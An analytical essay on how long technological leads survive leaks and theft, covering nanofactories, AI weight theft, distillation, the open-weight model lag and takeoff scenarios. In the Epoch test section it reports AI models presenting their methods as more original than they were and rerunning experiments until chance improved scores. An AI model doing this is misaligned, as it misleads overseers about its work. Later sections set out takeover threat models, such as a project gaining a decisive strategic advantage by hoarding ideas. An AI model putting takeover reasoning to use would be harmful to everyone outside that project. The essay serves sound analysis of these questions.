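A firm that could copy its own nanofactory would avoid one common source of leaks, its suppliers. Tupolev needed some 900 factories and institutes to make his copy of the B-29, and people at any of them might have talked. The firm would buy only chemicals and electricity and make everything else itself, so there would be no toolmakers or parts suppliers to wonder what it was doing. Someone who stole one of its machines could also make more without involving suppliers.

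The speed of copying decides how much this matters. Anissimov's figure of fifteen hours per copy is a little slower than Phoenix's estimate of 9 to 12 hours. Phoenix started from Ralph Merkle's design for a single microscopic assembler, which would take 28 hours to place a billion atoms. Merkle thought its internal parts could work about ten times faster without one awkward feature of the design, which gives a production cycle of roughly three hours. The factory makes 4 kilograms of material per cycle and weighs about twice that, so it needs two or three cycles to make its own weight, plus another to replace blocks damaged by background radiation, for a total of three or four. Fifteen hours is the lower end of Phoenix's estimate for building a factory twice as large.

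If every machine copies itself in fifteen hours, a firm that starts with one would have 2,048 after a week, which is long enough for 11 complete doublings. If only the original machine made copies, it would need three and a half years to make the other 2,047.

The result depends heavily on the copying time. The last column is based on Phoenix's design, in which each factory uses about 200 kilowatts at full speed.

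| Time per copy | Complete doublings in a week | Factories after a week | Power to run them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 hours | 18 | 262,144 | 52 gigawatts |
| 12 hours | 14 | 16,384 | 3.3 gigawatts |
| 15 hours | 11 | 2,048 | 0.4 gigawatts |
| 24 hours | 7 | 128 | 0.03 gigawatts |

These figures assume that every copy works, starts copying at once and makes nothing but more copies, and that the firm never runs short of chemicals, cooling or electricity. Phoenix called his three-hour cycle "plausible, though not defensible", because nobody had designed the microscopic fabricators in detail.

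Electricity would probably run short first. The 2,047 new factories would weigh about 19 tonnes, which one large lorry could carry, but running them all would take the output of a medium-sized power station. A firm with a one-gigawatt station to itself could run 5,000 at once. After that, the number of factories would stop doubling and grow by about 12,000 a day, by Phoenix's estimate. In a 2014 conversation with Open Philanthropy, he said that a factory able to copy itself in a day could yield a billion in a month, given the raw materials. At 200 kilowatts each, a billion factories would use about ten times as much power as humanity does now.

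Phoenix answered that the factories could make solar collectors. An engineer writing as selenite0 objected in 2004 that each new factory would then need its own power supply and cooling plant, which would take much longer to build than the factory itself. Phoenix admitted that he had not calculated the weight of the cooling plant. Selenite0 also doubted that the first self-copying factory would make anything as well as a specialised factory could, so it would prove that the idea worked without changing the world. If selenite0 is right, neither a firm nor a thief could turn one machine into thousands within a week.

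The firm would also face a delay at the start, because its first working device would probably be a single fabricator, far too small to see. The fabricator would have to build a slightly larger machine, which would build a larger one, and so on through about 60 stages. Phoenix calculated that this would take about 40 days if every design worked first time, and in the interview with Rawstern he allowed about three months. A rival that stole a factory would skip all of this, but one with only the drawings would have to make the first fabricator, which he thought would take a well-funded project several years, and then go through the same stages.

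Vassar's few years therefore apply only if nobody steals a machine. Suppose the nearest rival needs three years to develop its own nanofactory but steals one after ten months. Even if the rival then takes a month to make enough copies, the firm's lead is only 11 months.

### A secret that outlasted the lead

A government might be better than a company at guarding its machines, but secrecy would still limit what it could do with them. Nanowerk's *Secret military nanotechnology development* (2007) includes a fictional account of such a case by the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. An American military project produces its first molecular manufacturing facility in February 2017. Cautious managers spend the next year testing it, although the researchers say they could have built several better generations in that time. Production begins in April 2018, and the first new devices take only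 six weeks from proposal to use.

The president fears how the public will react and allows only uses that won't expose the project, even if this wastes much of its potential. From 2019 the National Security Agency spreads millions of tiny surveillance devices across America, many disguised as the electronic tags that shops attach to goods. China, meanwhile, has had a secret project since 2012. It succeeds early in 2020, and in August China openly uses the technology to disarm North Korea. This surprises the Americans, because the CIA had found no sign of advanced Chinese research.

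In January 2021 hobbyists in Texas notice the tags on cereal boxes behaving oddly and find the surveillance devices. Other people trace the data to the agency. By then the American lead has been over for about a year. Independent invention ended it after three years, so better security would not have lengthened it. The story isn't evidence of how long a real lead would last, but the leak is plausible, because a government that can hide a factory still can't hide millions of its products scattered among the public.

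### A lead of one week

In a 2008 essay that considered a much shorter lead, the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether nanotechnology would spread gradually across many countries, as computers had, or let one group get far ahead of everyone else. Computers had never allowed anyone to take over the world, partly because a firm that writes better software still has to buy its chips and electricity from others. The owner of a nanofactory that could make its own parts and solar cells might not need anyone else, and could keep each improvement and use it to make the next.

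He then imagined 100 groups working on self-copying machines, one of which succeeds a week before the others. Freitas had calculated that some kinds of free-roaming, self-copying robots could spread across the Earth in two days. A week's lead might therefore be enough to take over the world.

Yudkowsky himself raised several objections to this. Having a large number of robots would not make the group a government. The group would also need weapons or a surveillance system, which somebody would have to design. A week might be far too short unless working designs were already available.

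He also pointed out that a machine can be partly self-copying. It might make 50% of its own parts, then 90%, then 99%, while its owner still bought one expensive computer chip for each copy. If 25 countries were improving their machines in this way, none of them would suddenly have self-copying factories while the others had nothing. By the time the leader's machines could copy themselves from raw materials in the environment, other countries would have machines that copied themselves from purified chemicals, and they would still have their nuclear missiles. Relying on bought parts would also make secrecy harder, because a firm that made 2,000 copies in a week and had to buy a chip for each would soon attract its supplier's attention.

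Debugging worried Yudkowsky more than manufacturing. He thought Drexler's *Nanosystems* was properly cautious except in assuming that a broken part would fail at once, visibly and without harming anything else. Programmers control every bit in a computer, but it still takes millions of programmers to make computers do what people want. So he was willing to believe that nanotechnology might arrive gradually, without giving any country or company a sudden advantage.

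But he still expected races to become less stable as machines took over more of their own supply chain. When a laboratory announces a battery that is 50% better, building the factories usually takes years, and many such batteries never reach the market. With nanofactories everywhere, an army might put the new battery into all its weapons within minutes, turning a small lead in design into a lead in equipment. Its rivals would have to decide at once how to respond.

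He took the idea further by imagining computer copies of human researchers that ran 10,000 times faster than people. A lead of fifty minutes would then give them almost a year of working time, which they could use to make themselves faster still. He didn't expect events to unfold this way. He claimed that such a world would need stronger stabilising forces than ours, not that it could never be stable.

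The arithmetic supports part of his argument. If two groups double their factories every fifteen hours and one starts a week earlier, it will have about 2,000 times as many as the other for as long as both keep doubling. But once the leader runs out of power or space, the other can catch up within about a week. To make its lead last, the leader would have to use its extra machines to stop its rival before then, which again requires working weapons.

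### Can a factory do without the rest of the economy?

Hanson had already questioned the idea of a self-sufficient factory in *Dreams of Autarky* (1999), which argued that people who write about the future expect too much self-sufficiency, or autarky. His other examples included space colonies, private legal systems and computers that think like people. He suspected that people still picture the small, largely independent tribes of our ancestors. People today are rich because they specialise and trade. A firm that makes only ball bearings gets very good at making them, and the benefit far outweighs the cost of shipping them around the world.

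Hanson called a factory that could make almost anything from a few chemicals "genie nanotech". At the time, manufacturing accounted for about 15% of the economy's output, and the machines and buildings it used accounted for about 5%. Nanotechnology by itself could make only the machines and buildings cheap. To make the rest of manufacturing cheap too, a single device would have to turn any design into a production process, check the quality, deal with the waste and recover from errors without human help. Hanson thought this would take far more advanced AI than existed in 1999.

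Phoenix's design, four years later, was partly an answer to this problem. He avoided the need for clever software by having thousands of identical fabricators repeat the same simple movements, with spares to replace any that failed. But he assumed that a reliable fabricator already existed and that somebody else supplied the chemicals. He also left most product design to people, so a firm with his factory would still need many engineers.

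Hanson was just as doubtful about what he called a "local singularity", in which a small country or large company improves its technology so quickly that it can take over the world before anyone stops it. This would require a technology in which progress depended only on the group's own advances and those advances were enough for conquest, and the world had never seen one. Isolated regions had generally grown more slowly than connected ones, so he expected a group that cut itself off to fall behind.

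Hanson's theory about tribal minds may explain why people like the idea of self-sufficiency, but it can't show that a nanofactory would need trade. His economic argument is better, though it applies less well to a firm with a secret, which might accept a slower and more wasteful factory to keep suppliers from finding out what it was doing. He accepted that a high degree of self-sufficiency was physically possible but doubted that people would find it worth the cost.

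In *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, Hanson later wrote that self-copying could give the first company or army to achieve it a large and sudden cost advantage. The size of the advantage would depend on what production had cost just before. As an invented example, a leader that makes drones for $10 each would have an enormous advantage over rivals that pay $100, but a small one over rivals whose partly self-copying machines already make them for $12. How suddenly the advantage appeared would depend on how fast the machines copied themselves, how far ahead the leader was, and whether it had product designs ready to use. Yudkowsky's objections in 2008 were about much the same factors.

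Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed the takeover question by email on 17 September 1999, after Hanson circulated his essay. Hanson wrote that people usually feared a takeover by a small laboratory, a fear he found hard to take seriously. Yudkowsky largely agreed. He thought a sudden takeover would need at least a small country or a very large corporate laboratory, and more likely a large country, unless AI could already do much of the design work. Hanson replied "Fair enough" and changed his essay accordingly.

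Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about how hard conquest would be. Yudkowsky thought even crude nanotechnology would be enough to conquer most countries if it could get past their security and set off small explosions in exactly the right places. Hanson replied that this vastly underestimated the difficulty of taking over the world. Neither went into detail. Bombs in the right places might kill a government's leaders, but whoever planted them would still have to rule the country, as Yudkowsky noted nine years later.

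Yudkowsky was more worried about what would happen if a small laboratory did make the breakthrough, because "more than one large power might get ahold of the technology". A small firm like Vassar's might keep its machine from other companies for years, but any government that understood what the firm had would want a copy. The firm would have much less protection than Los Alamos, which had an army to guard it and still failed to stop Soviet spies. If two governments each stole a copy in the same month, the firm would lose its lead, and neither government would have much of a lead over the other.

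## Secrecy among AI developers

A trained AI model is the nearest thing today to Vassar's self-copying factory. It consists of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. Anyone who copies the file of weights has the model. Unlike Vassar's firm, AI developers usually sell access to their models within months of making them, so rivals can buy access too.

An AI developer can try to hide both the fact that a model has some new ability (the existence secret) and the methods behind that ability (the design secret), such as how staff chose and filtered the training text and ran the training. A thief would want the model's weights.

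Companies such as Meta and DeepSeek have released *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download, while customers can use *closed* models only through a service the developer controls. Even open-weight developers keep much of the design secret. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Anyone can copy such a model, but making a better one requires working out much of the recipe again.

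### AlphaFold 2 and o1

AlphaFold 2, developed by Google's DeepMind laboratory, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. On 30 November 2020 the organisers of a blind contest for such programs announced that its median score was 92.4 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements. DeepMind outlined its method at the contest's conference but gave too little detail for others to rebuild the program.

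David Baker's group at the University of Washington, which had come second in the contest, tried out ideas from DeepMind's outline. On 15 June 2021, six and a half months after the announcement, it posted a paper on its own program, RoseTTAFold, which was nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 2. But AlphaFold 2 had made its contest predictions in the summer of 2020, so its lead over RoseTTAFold was closer to a year. DeepMind published its full method and code a month after the RoseTTAFold paper.

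The second case is OpenAI's o1, a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI released a preview on 12 September 2024, with graphs showing that results improved with more training and more thinking time. It did not explain the training method, and it hid the raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of a similar model. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's preview, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, with the weights and a paper describing the method. Another Chinese company, Moonshot, announced its own reasoning model the same day.

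DeepSeek's method, reinforcement learning, was fairly simple. The company gave its model problems with answers that a computer could check, had it make many attempts at each, and adjusted the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. An experimental version that learned to reason this way, without worked examples, improved from 16% to 71% on a difficult American mathematics contest.

DeepSeek also had less to build because it already had a strong pretrained model. Developers first *pretrain* a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, then apply reinforcement learning. The *pretraining loss* measures how badly the model predicts text after the first stage, so lower is better. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article on figures published by OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic, o1 had almost the same pretraining loss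 as OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. Yet o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's general index of ability, and GPT-4o scored only 127. Most of the improvement therefore came after pretraining, and DeepSeek needed only that second stage.

OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later denied doing so deliberately but acknowledged that its web data contained text those models had generated. DeepSeek is unlikely to have copied o1's raw reasoning, because users never saw it.

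As with AlphaFold 2, the 130 days leave out part of the lead. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had a project called Q\*, which could solve school-level mathematics problems. In July 2024, it reported that Q\* had become the project that later produced o1. If Q\* counts as the first working prototype, the lead was at least 14 months.

### The gap between closed and open-weight models

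Several organisations now track how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, it measures the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well to the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

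By this measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. The best open-weight model's lag grows by a day every day until a better one appears, so by 3 December it was 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at release, which matches the time since OpenAI previewed o1.

The research group Epoch AI used its own index, which combines many benchmarks, and found an average lag of four months, or 8 index points, since January 2026. Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. Mozilla used data on the length of tasks that a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long they take a human.

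The gap seems to be wider for hacking skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on a separate Epoch index for cybersecurity. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a similar comparison by a British government institute.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General test scores | 3 months (6 for American models) |
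| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General test scores | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task completed | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | Hacking skills | 6–7 months |
| British institute, August 2026 | Hacking skills | 4–7 months |

Mozilla also estimated how fast the length of tasks that models could handle was growing. For closed models it doubled every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months meant the best closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models could. For open-weight models it doubled every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, the open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. That is far from certain, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap on its own index had widened slightly since October 2025.

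These figures measure secrecy only indirectly. A developer that releases its weights may have had the model for some time before the release, or may have trained it partly on a closed model's answers. Rivals that keep their own weights closed may also trail the leader by less. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six months to a year.

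### Learning from a rival's answers

A rival can learn from a closed model without stealing anything from the developer's computers. It can use *distillation*, sending the model many questions and training its own model to imitate the answers. If the answers include the reasoning, the rival's model can also learn how to work through problems.

In a DeepSeek experiment, a small model learned to reason much better by imitating R1 than by trial and error. DeepSeek trained the model, which came from Alibaba and was much smaller than R1, on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from R1, and it scored 73% on the mathematics contest. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to the same model, it scored only 47%.

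In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, it counted more than 16 million exchanges: about 150,000 by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek that month in a memo to a US congressional committee. Google reported a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its reasoning.

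Anthropic had commercial reasons to make these accusations, and it used the accusations to argue for tighter controls on chip exports. The number of exchanges is also weak evidence of how much the accused companies learned. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are fewer than a fifth of the number of examples in its own experiment with R1, too few to account for much of a leading model's abilities. MiniMax's 13 million could have helped it considerably if most of them were useful.

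Developers have tried several ways to stop competitors from training models on their models' outputs, a practice called distillation. OpenAI shows users a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. Anthropic looks for accounts that show suspicious coordination, checks identities more strictly and shares what it finds with other developers. It has also worked on making its outputs less useful for training. These measures make distillation harder, but developers still have to give paying customers good answers, and a competitor can save those answers.

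Rivals can start distilling a model, which means training their own models on its outputs, on the day it is released. This gives them some of the model's abilities, but not its weights or the methods used to train it, and they need a capable model of their own to train. Distillation should therefore help a rival that is a few months behind more than one that is just starting.

### Staff and stolen files

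AI researchers change employers often, and a few can take a good deal of knowledge about what worked and what failed with them. California, where most leading American developers are based, does not enforce agreements that bar departing staff from joining a competitor. In Britain, DeepMind has reportedly paid some staff not to work for competitors for up to a year after leaving. The best open-weight model is three months behind the best closed models, so much of what a researcher knows is out of date after a year away.

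Trade-secret lawsuits mostly concern files. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of copying confidential material before taking a job at OpenAI. It sued OpenAI the next month, alleging a wider effort to obtain xAI's secrets by hiring its staff. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI but let xAI file a new one. She found that xAI had described misconduct by departing employees without showing that OpenAI had encouraged it or used the material they took.

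Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. Most were about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. He first pasted the documents into a notes program, which helped him avoid detection. He was secretly working with technology companies in China at the time. Google discovered the copying only in December 2023. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

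Outsiders can also obtain methods. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of the company's technology from staff discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told its staff about the breach in April 2023 but not the public, so for more than a year the public would have thought the discussions were still secret.

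### Theft of the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights does not need to learn the methods. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could transmit it in a little over two hours. If the owner limits traffic leaving the building to one megabyte per second, the theft takes almost 12 days, and security staff have a better chance of noticing it.

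*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to attack a developer, from bribing staff to tampering with hardware before delivery. It sets out five levels of security, from level 1, which should stop amateurs, to level 5, which should stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND judged that companies could not yet reach level 5 and would need help from governments to do so. It recommended keeping the weights on a small number of well-guarded systems and cutting the number of people with access.

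The best-known leaks of model weights didn't require sophisticated attacks. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 an unknown user published a model that turned out to belong to the French company Mistral, whose chief executive blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. Both developers had already shared the weights with outsiders, so these cases don't show how hard it is to steal weights that a developer keeps in-house, and a spy who stole such weights would have every reason to hide the theft.

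In late 2026, partly because it was worried about its security, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The main reasons for the delay were to protect the weights better and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend, according to the announcement as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he might extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

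Six weeks is a large part of a lead that may last only a few months. But the six weeks would be worthwhile if a rival would otherwise steal the weights on the day the model is finished, leaving almost no lead.

Someone who steals a model's weights still needs chips to run it. One copy of a large model may need only a server or two, but serving millions of customers takes data centres. The thief also doesn't get the models the owner develops later. The thief can train the stolen model further, but the weights alone don't reveal the original training data or the experiments that failed.

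### Chips and unpublished methods

A rival that can't steal the weights has to train its own model, which takes a great deal of computing. Suppose a training run needs 10^26 operations, a threshold used in several American AI laws, and each chip performs 400 trillion operations per second. The run would take about 290 days with 10,000 chips, or 29 days with 100,000.

Since 2022 the American government has restricted exports of the best AI chips to China, but Chinese developers could still rent them in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips going to data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains. According to unnamed sources in *The Business Times* that month, the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or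 more if it entirely loses access to rented chips abroad.

Longer gaps between releases would increase the average lag even if each new model were no further behind at release. If a developer's models are three months behind at release and it releases one every six months, its lag grows from three months to nine between releases and averages six. If it releases one a year, its lag grows from three months to fifteen and averages nine.

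The computing power needed for a single training run matters less than it used to. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says that improvements in methods have dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable in the world at the time, needed fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, reinforcement learning and making artificial training data.

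If Kaplan is right, a rival that learned Anthropic's methods could train a comparable model with fewer chips than outsiders had assumed. Limiting a rival's chips would therefore do less to protect a lead once the methods had leaked. It would still slow a rival that had to discover the methods itself, because discovery takes many experiments, which also require chips.

The choice of training data may be a large part of what developers are hiding. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, then compared how much computing the models needed to reach the same test results. Better data cut the computing needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer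 than 10^26, so the proportions could be different for leading models. They could also test only published methods, and the balance may be different for unpublished ones.

AI may eventually help rivals reinvent such methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an early test by Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each got 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a better way of training a model after pretraining. Epoch compared the results with a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had recently published the technique, but neither model had seen it.

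On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's improvement, but it made training much slower, and the figure was 15% with training time taken into account. Fable 5's method did not improve results. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both presented their methods as more original than they were.

Epoch then tested newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the published technique, but still fell short of the original result. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and stopped after several disappointing experiments. Like the British laboratories that tried to build a laser from journal articles, these models had trouble making a published method work.

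The test suggests that in autumn 2026 a developer could not simply ask an AI model to rediscover a competitor's secret method. It is weak evidence about 2027, because it covered only one technique, the budget was small by the standards of a large developer, and the model had no human colleagues to ask for help. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released stronger models since.

### Models that nobody outside can use

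Leading developers have trouble hiding that a new model exists. In March 2026 *Fortune* found a draft announcement of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in a publicly accessible online file store, less than two weeks before the company announced the model. In November Axios, relying on more than two dozen sources, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models that many of their employees no longer believed the companies could safely release (Mills 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). One option staff were debating was to keep future models for internal use only, according to a summary of that report (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can*).

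Dozens of people talked to a journalist about the models, but the journalist's report did not explain how to build one. The sources wanted to warn the public about the danger, and publishing instructions would have made it worse. Sources recruited by a spy might have revealed how to build one.

The companies have also disclosed some of this themselves. On 22 November OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models, including an unreleased one from that month. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Kaplan replied in December with Anthropic's figures. Rivals can infer from such figures that pretraining is still producing gains, which may encourage them to spend more on it, but they cannot work out from them how to get the same results.

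Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of how far its private models are ahead of its public ones. The scores below are on the company's own index and come from 机器之心.

| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 (released) | About 1 September 2026 | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 175.8 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 (released) | 9 November 2026 | 179.4 |
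| Internal model | November 2026 | 186.3 |

In September, Anthropic already had a model that scored higher than the one it released six to ten weeks later. By November, its best internal model was 6.9 points ahead of Fable 5.2. The score of Anthropic's best released model rose 9.5 points in the five months between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 in November, so a 6.9-point lead equals three to four months of progress at that pace.

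Raschka's chart can't include private models, and he notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with them. Correcting for this might make little difference for Kimi K3.1 Pro. It matched Fable 5.1, and Anthropic's August model scored only slightly higher than Fable 5.1, at most a month earlier. But Anthropic published figures for only three internal models, and an earlier one might have reached the same score.

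The correction would be much larger for a model that its developer never offered to the public. Rivals could not distil it, and independent testers could not compare it with other models unless the developer gave them access. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, which would help outsiders judge how capable such a model was, but a government laboratory or a less open company might not make that promise.

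Public scores can't show how far ahead a developer is if it keeps its best models private. If a developer stopped releasing models tomorrow but kept improving them, open-weight models would match its last public model within a few months, and it would appear to have lost its lead on a chart like Raschka's. Its real lead might have grown to a year, or a rival with an equally good private model might already have ended it.

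## What leaks mean for races and for takeoff

The value of a year's lead depends on how fast the technology is improving. In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom applies this to an AI *takeoff*, a period in which AI improves far faster than before. He asks whether one project could come out of it with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for world domination.

As Grace summarises the chapter, a project gets this advantage if the gap between its abilities and everyone else's becomes big enough, and a faster takeoff makes the gap bigger. Suppose two projects improve at the same speed and one is always four months ahead. If ability were something one could measure in simple multiples, the leader's AI would be this many times better:

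| Time for ability to double | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.26 times |
| 1 month | 16 times |
| 1 week | About 170,000 times |

Bostrom thought a second project could begin its own takeoff before the leader finished and still be far behind when the leader reached superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything. His table of Cold War races suggested that leaders are usually a few months to a few years ahead. With a lead that long, a week-long takeoff would probably end before any rival's began, while one lasting decades would give rivals many chances to catch up.

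Leaks shorten the leader's head start, which a takeoff would turn into a larger gap in ability. If ability doubles every month and a theft cuts the lead from four months to one, the leader goes from having 16 times its rival's ability to having twice as much.

A very capable AI would not necessarily give anyone a decisive strategic advantage. Grace points out that copies of it might work for many different owners, as usually happens with new technology.

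### Why technologies usually spread

The AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote the opposing case for Grace's reading group. He argued that a small group with a better technology normally sells or leases it, because the technology earns more when more people use it. The group also does further research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless its advantage outweighs its small size. Countries at war have a reason to hold technology back, but they still share it with allies, so Christiano expected at most a handful of competing factions.

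He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. It would then be doing $10 trillion worth of work a year, about an eighth of what the world economy produced at the time. He thought a jump that large was conceivable but unlikely, and added in the comments that after a 1,000-fold jump the team would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. A company that spends $100 billion a year would need only a 100-fold jump to do the same amount of work.

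The commenter diegocaleiro objected that a project would need to overpower only the world's armies, not its whole economy, and could steal what it didn't earn. Christiano replied that AI looked better suited to producing things than to fighting. He expected a dominant firm to have its assets seized before it seized anyone else's. Another commenter brought up Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred men. Others answered that European diseases and large numbers of local rebels had contributed much to those conquests.

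Christiano saw one way for a small group to win without such a jump. If AI research suddenly became far more valuable than everything else, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%. But the shift would have to surprise investors, who would otherwise have already bid up the company's value or funded competitors.

### Getting ahead by publishing nothing

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, started from Christiano's own forecast that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that even then there was at least a 30% chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

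He first considered how long a lead would have to be. He thought that at several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier. For example, he thought the Germany of 1939 could have conquered the world of 1910. It might have run out of fuel first, since nobody in 1910 produced enough for an army of tanks and aircraft. If progress were 10 times faster, a three-year lead should be as good as a 30-year lead was then. If it were 100 times faster, a lead of less than four months would be enough.

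He then needed to explain how anyone could get that far ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. In his model, each project produces ideas at its own rate and either publishes or hoards them. A project can use every published idea and its own hoard, but not other projects' hoards. A project therefore needs only the largest hoard to be ahead of every rival.

As an invented example, suppose a leader has 100 rivals. Each rival produces ten ideas a year, publishes eight and keeps two secret. The leader produces twelve and publishes none.

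| End of year | Published ideas | Ideas each rival can use | Ideas the leader can use | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 802 | 812 | 10 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 1,604 | 1,624 | 20 |
| 3 | 2,400 | 2,406 | 2,436 | 30 |

The leader has produced barely 1% of the world's ideas, but it can use more of them than anyone else. Its rivals have kept a total of 600 ideas secret, but this helps them little because none of them can use the others' secrets. If having more ideas also made research faster, the leader's advantage would grow more quickly.

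If every secret idea leaks to everyone after a year, the leader has only its latest twelve ideas to itself, and each rival has only its latest two. The leader therefore stays ten ideas ahead of each rival, however long the race lasts.

Kokotajlo's argument therefore depended on leaks staying slow. He claimed that research could go 10 to 100 times faster while leaks and successful spying increased only a little, because people, companies, governments and the internet would be much the same. He wasn't very confident of this, since new AI tools might make spying either easier or harder. Britain had failed to keep its inventions at home during the Industrial Revolution, but he thought a whole economy leaks much more than one AI project.

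In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff. The front-runner starts a year ahead, but spying, leaks and sales cut its lead to six months. Kokotajlo equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but at 10 to 100 times the speed, they would equal only 5 to 50 years. By his 30-year standard, a six-month lead would be enough only if progress were at least 60 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution.

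The leader would also need money. DeepMind was losing around a billion dollars a year for its parent company in 2019, so Kokotajlo thought a project could rely on investors for about five years. That is less plausible in an economy growing very fast, where an investor who is rich now may be poor in three years compared with the firms that have been selling AI. A developer can earn its own money by selling access to a model and keeping the methods secret, as AI companies do now, although customers can then distil the model. A government could instead tax the companies that sell AI and spend the money on a project that sells nothing.

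Rivals might also pool their ideas against a hoarder. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder to organise than a trade embargo, because AI progress depended largely on a few talented people talking face to face. If progress depends more on computing power, a coalition with more chips than the hoarder could compete without sharing many ideas.

### Ideas ahead and months ahead

A few months later Kokotajlo found a mistake in his argument that, as far as he could tell, no commenter had caught. He explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had mixed up two measures of a lead, how many more ideas the leader has and how long a rival will take to have as many as the leader has now.

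The two measures can give very different impressions. After three years in the example above, the leader is 30 ideas ahead. But each rival gains 802 ideas a year, mostly from other people's publications, so it needs only two weeks to gain 30 more. (It would not necessarily gain the same 30, and one of the leader's might be worth more than a thousand ordinary ones.)

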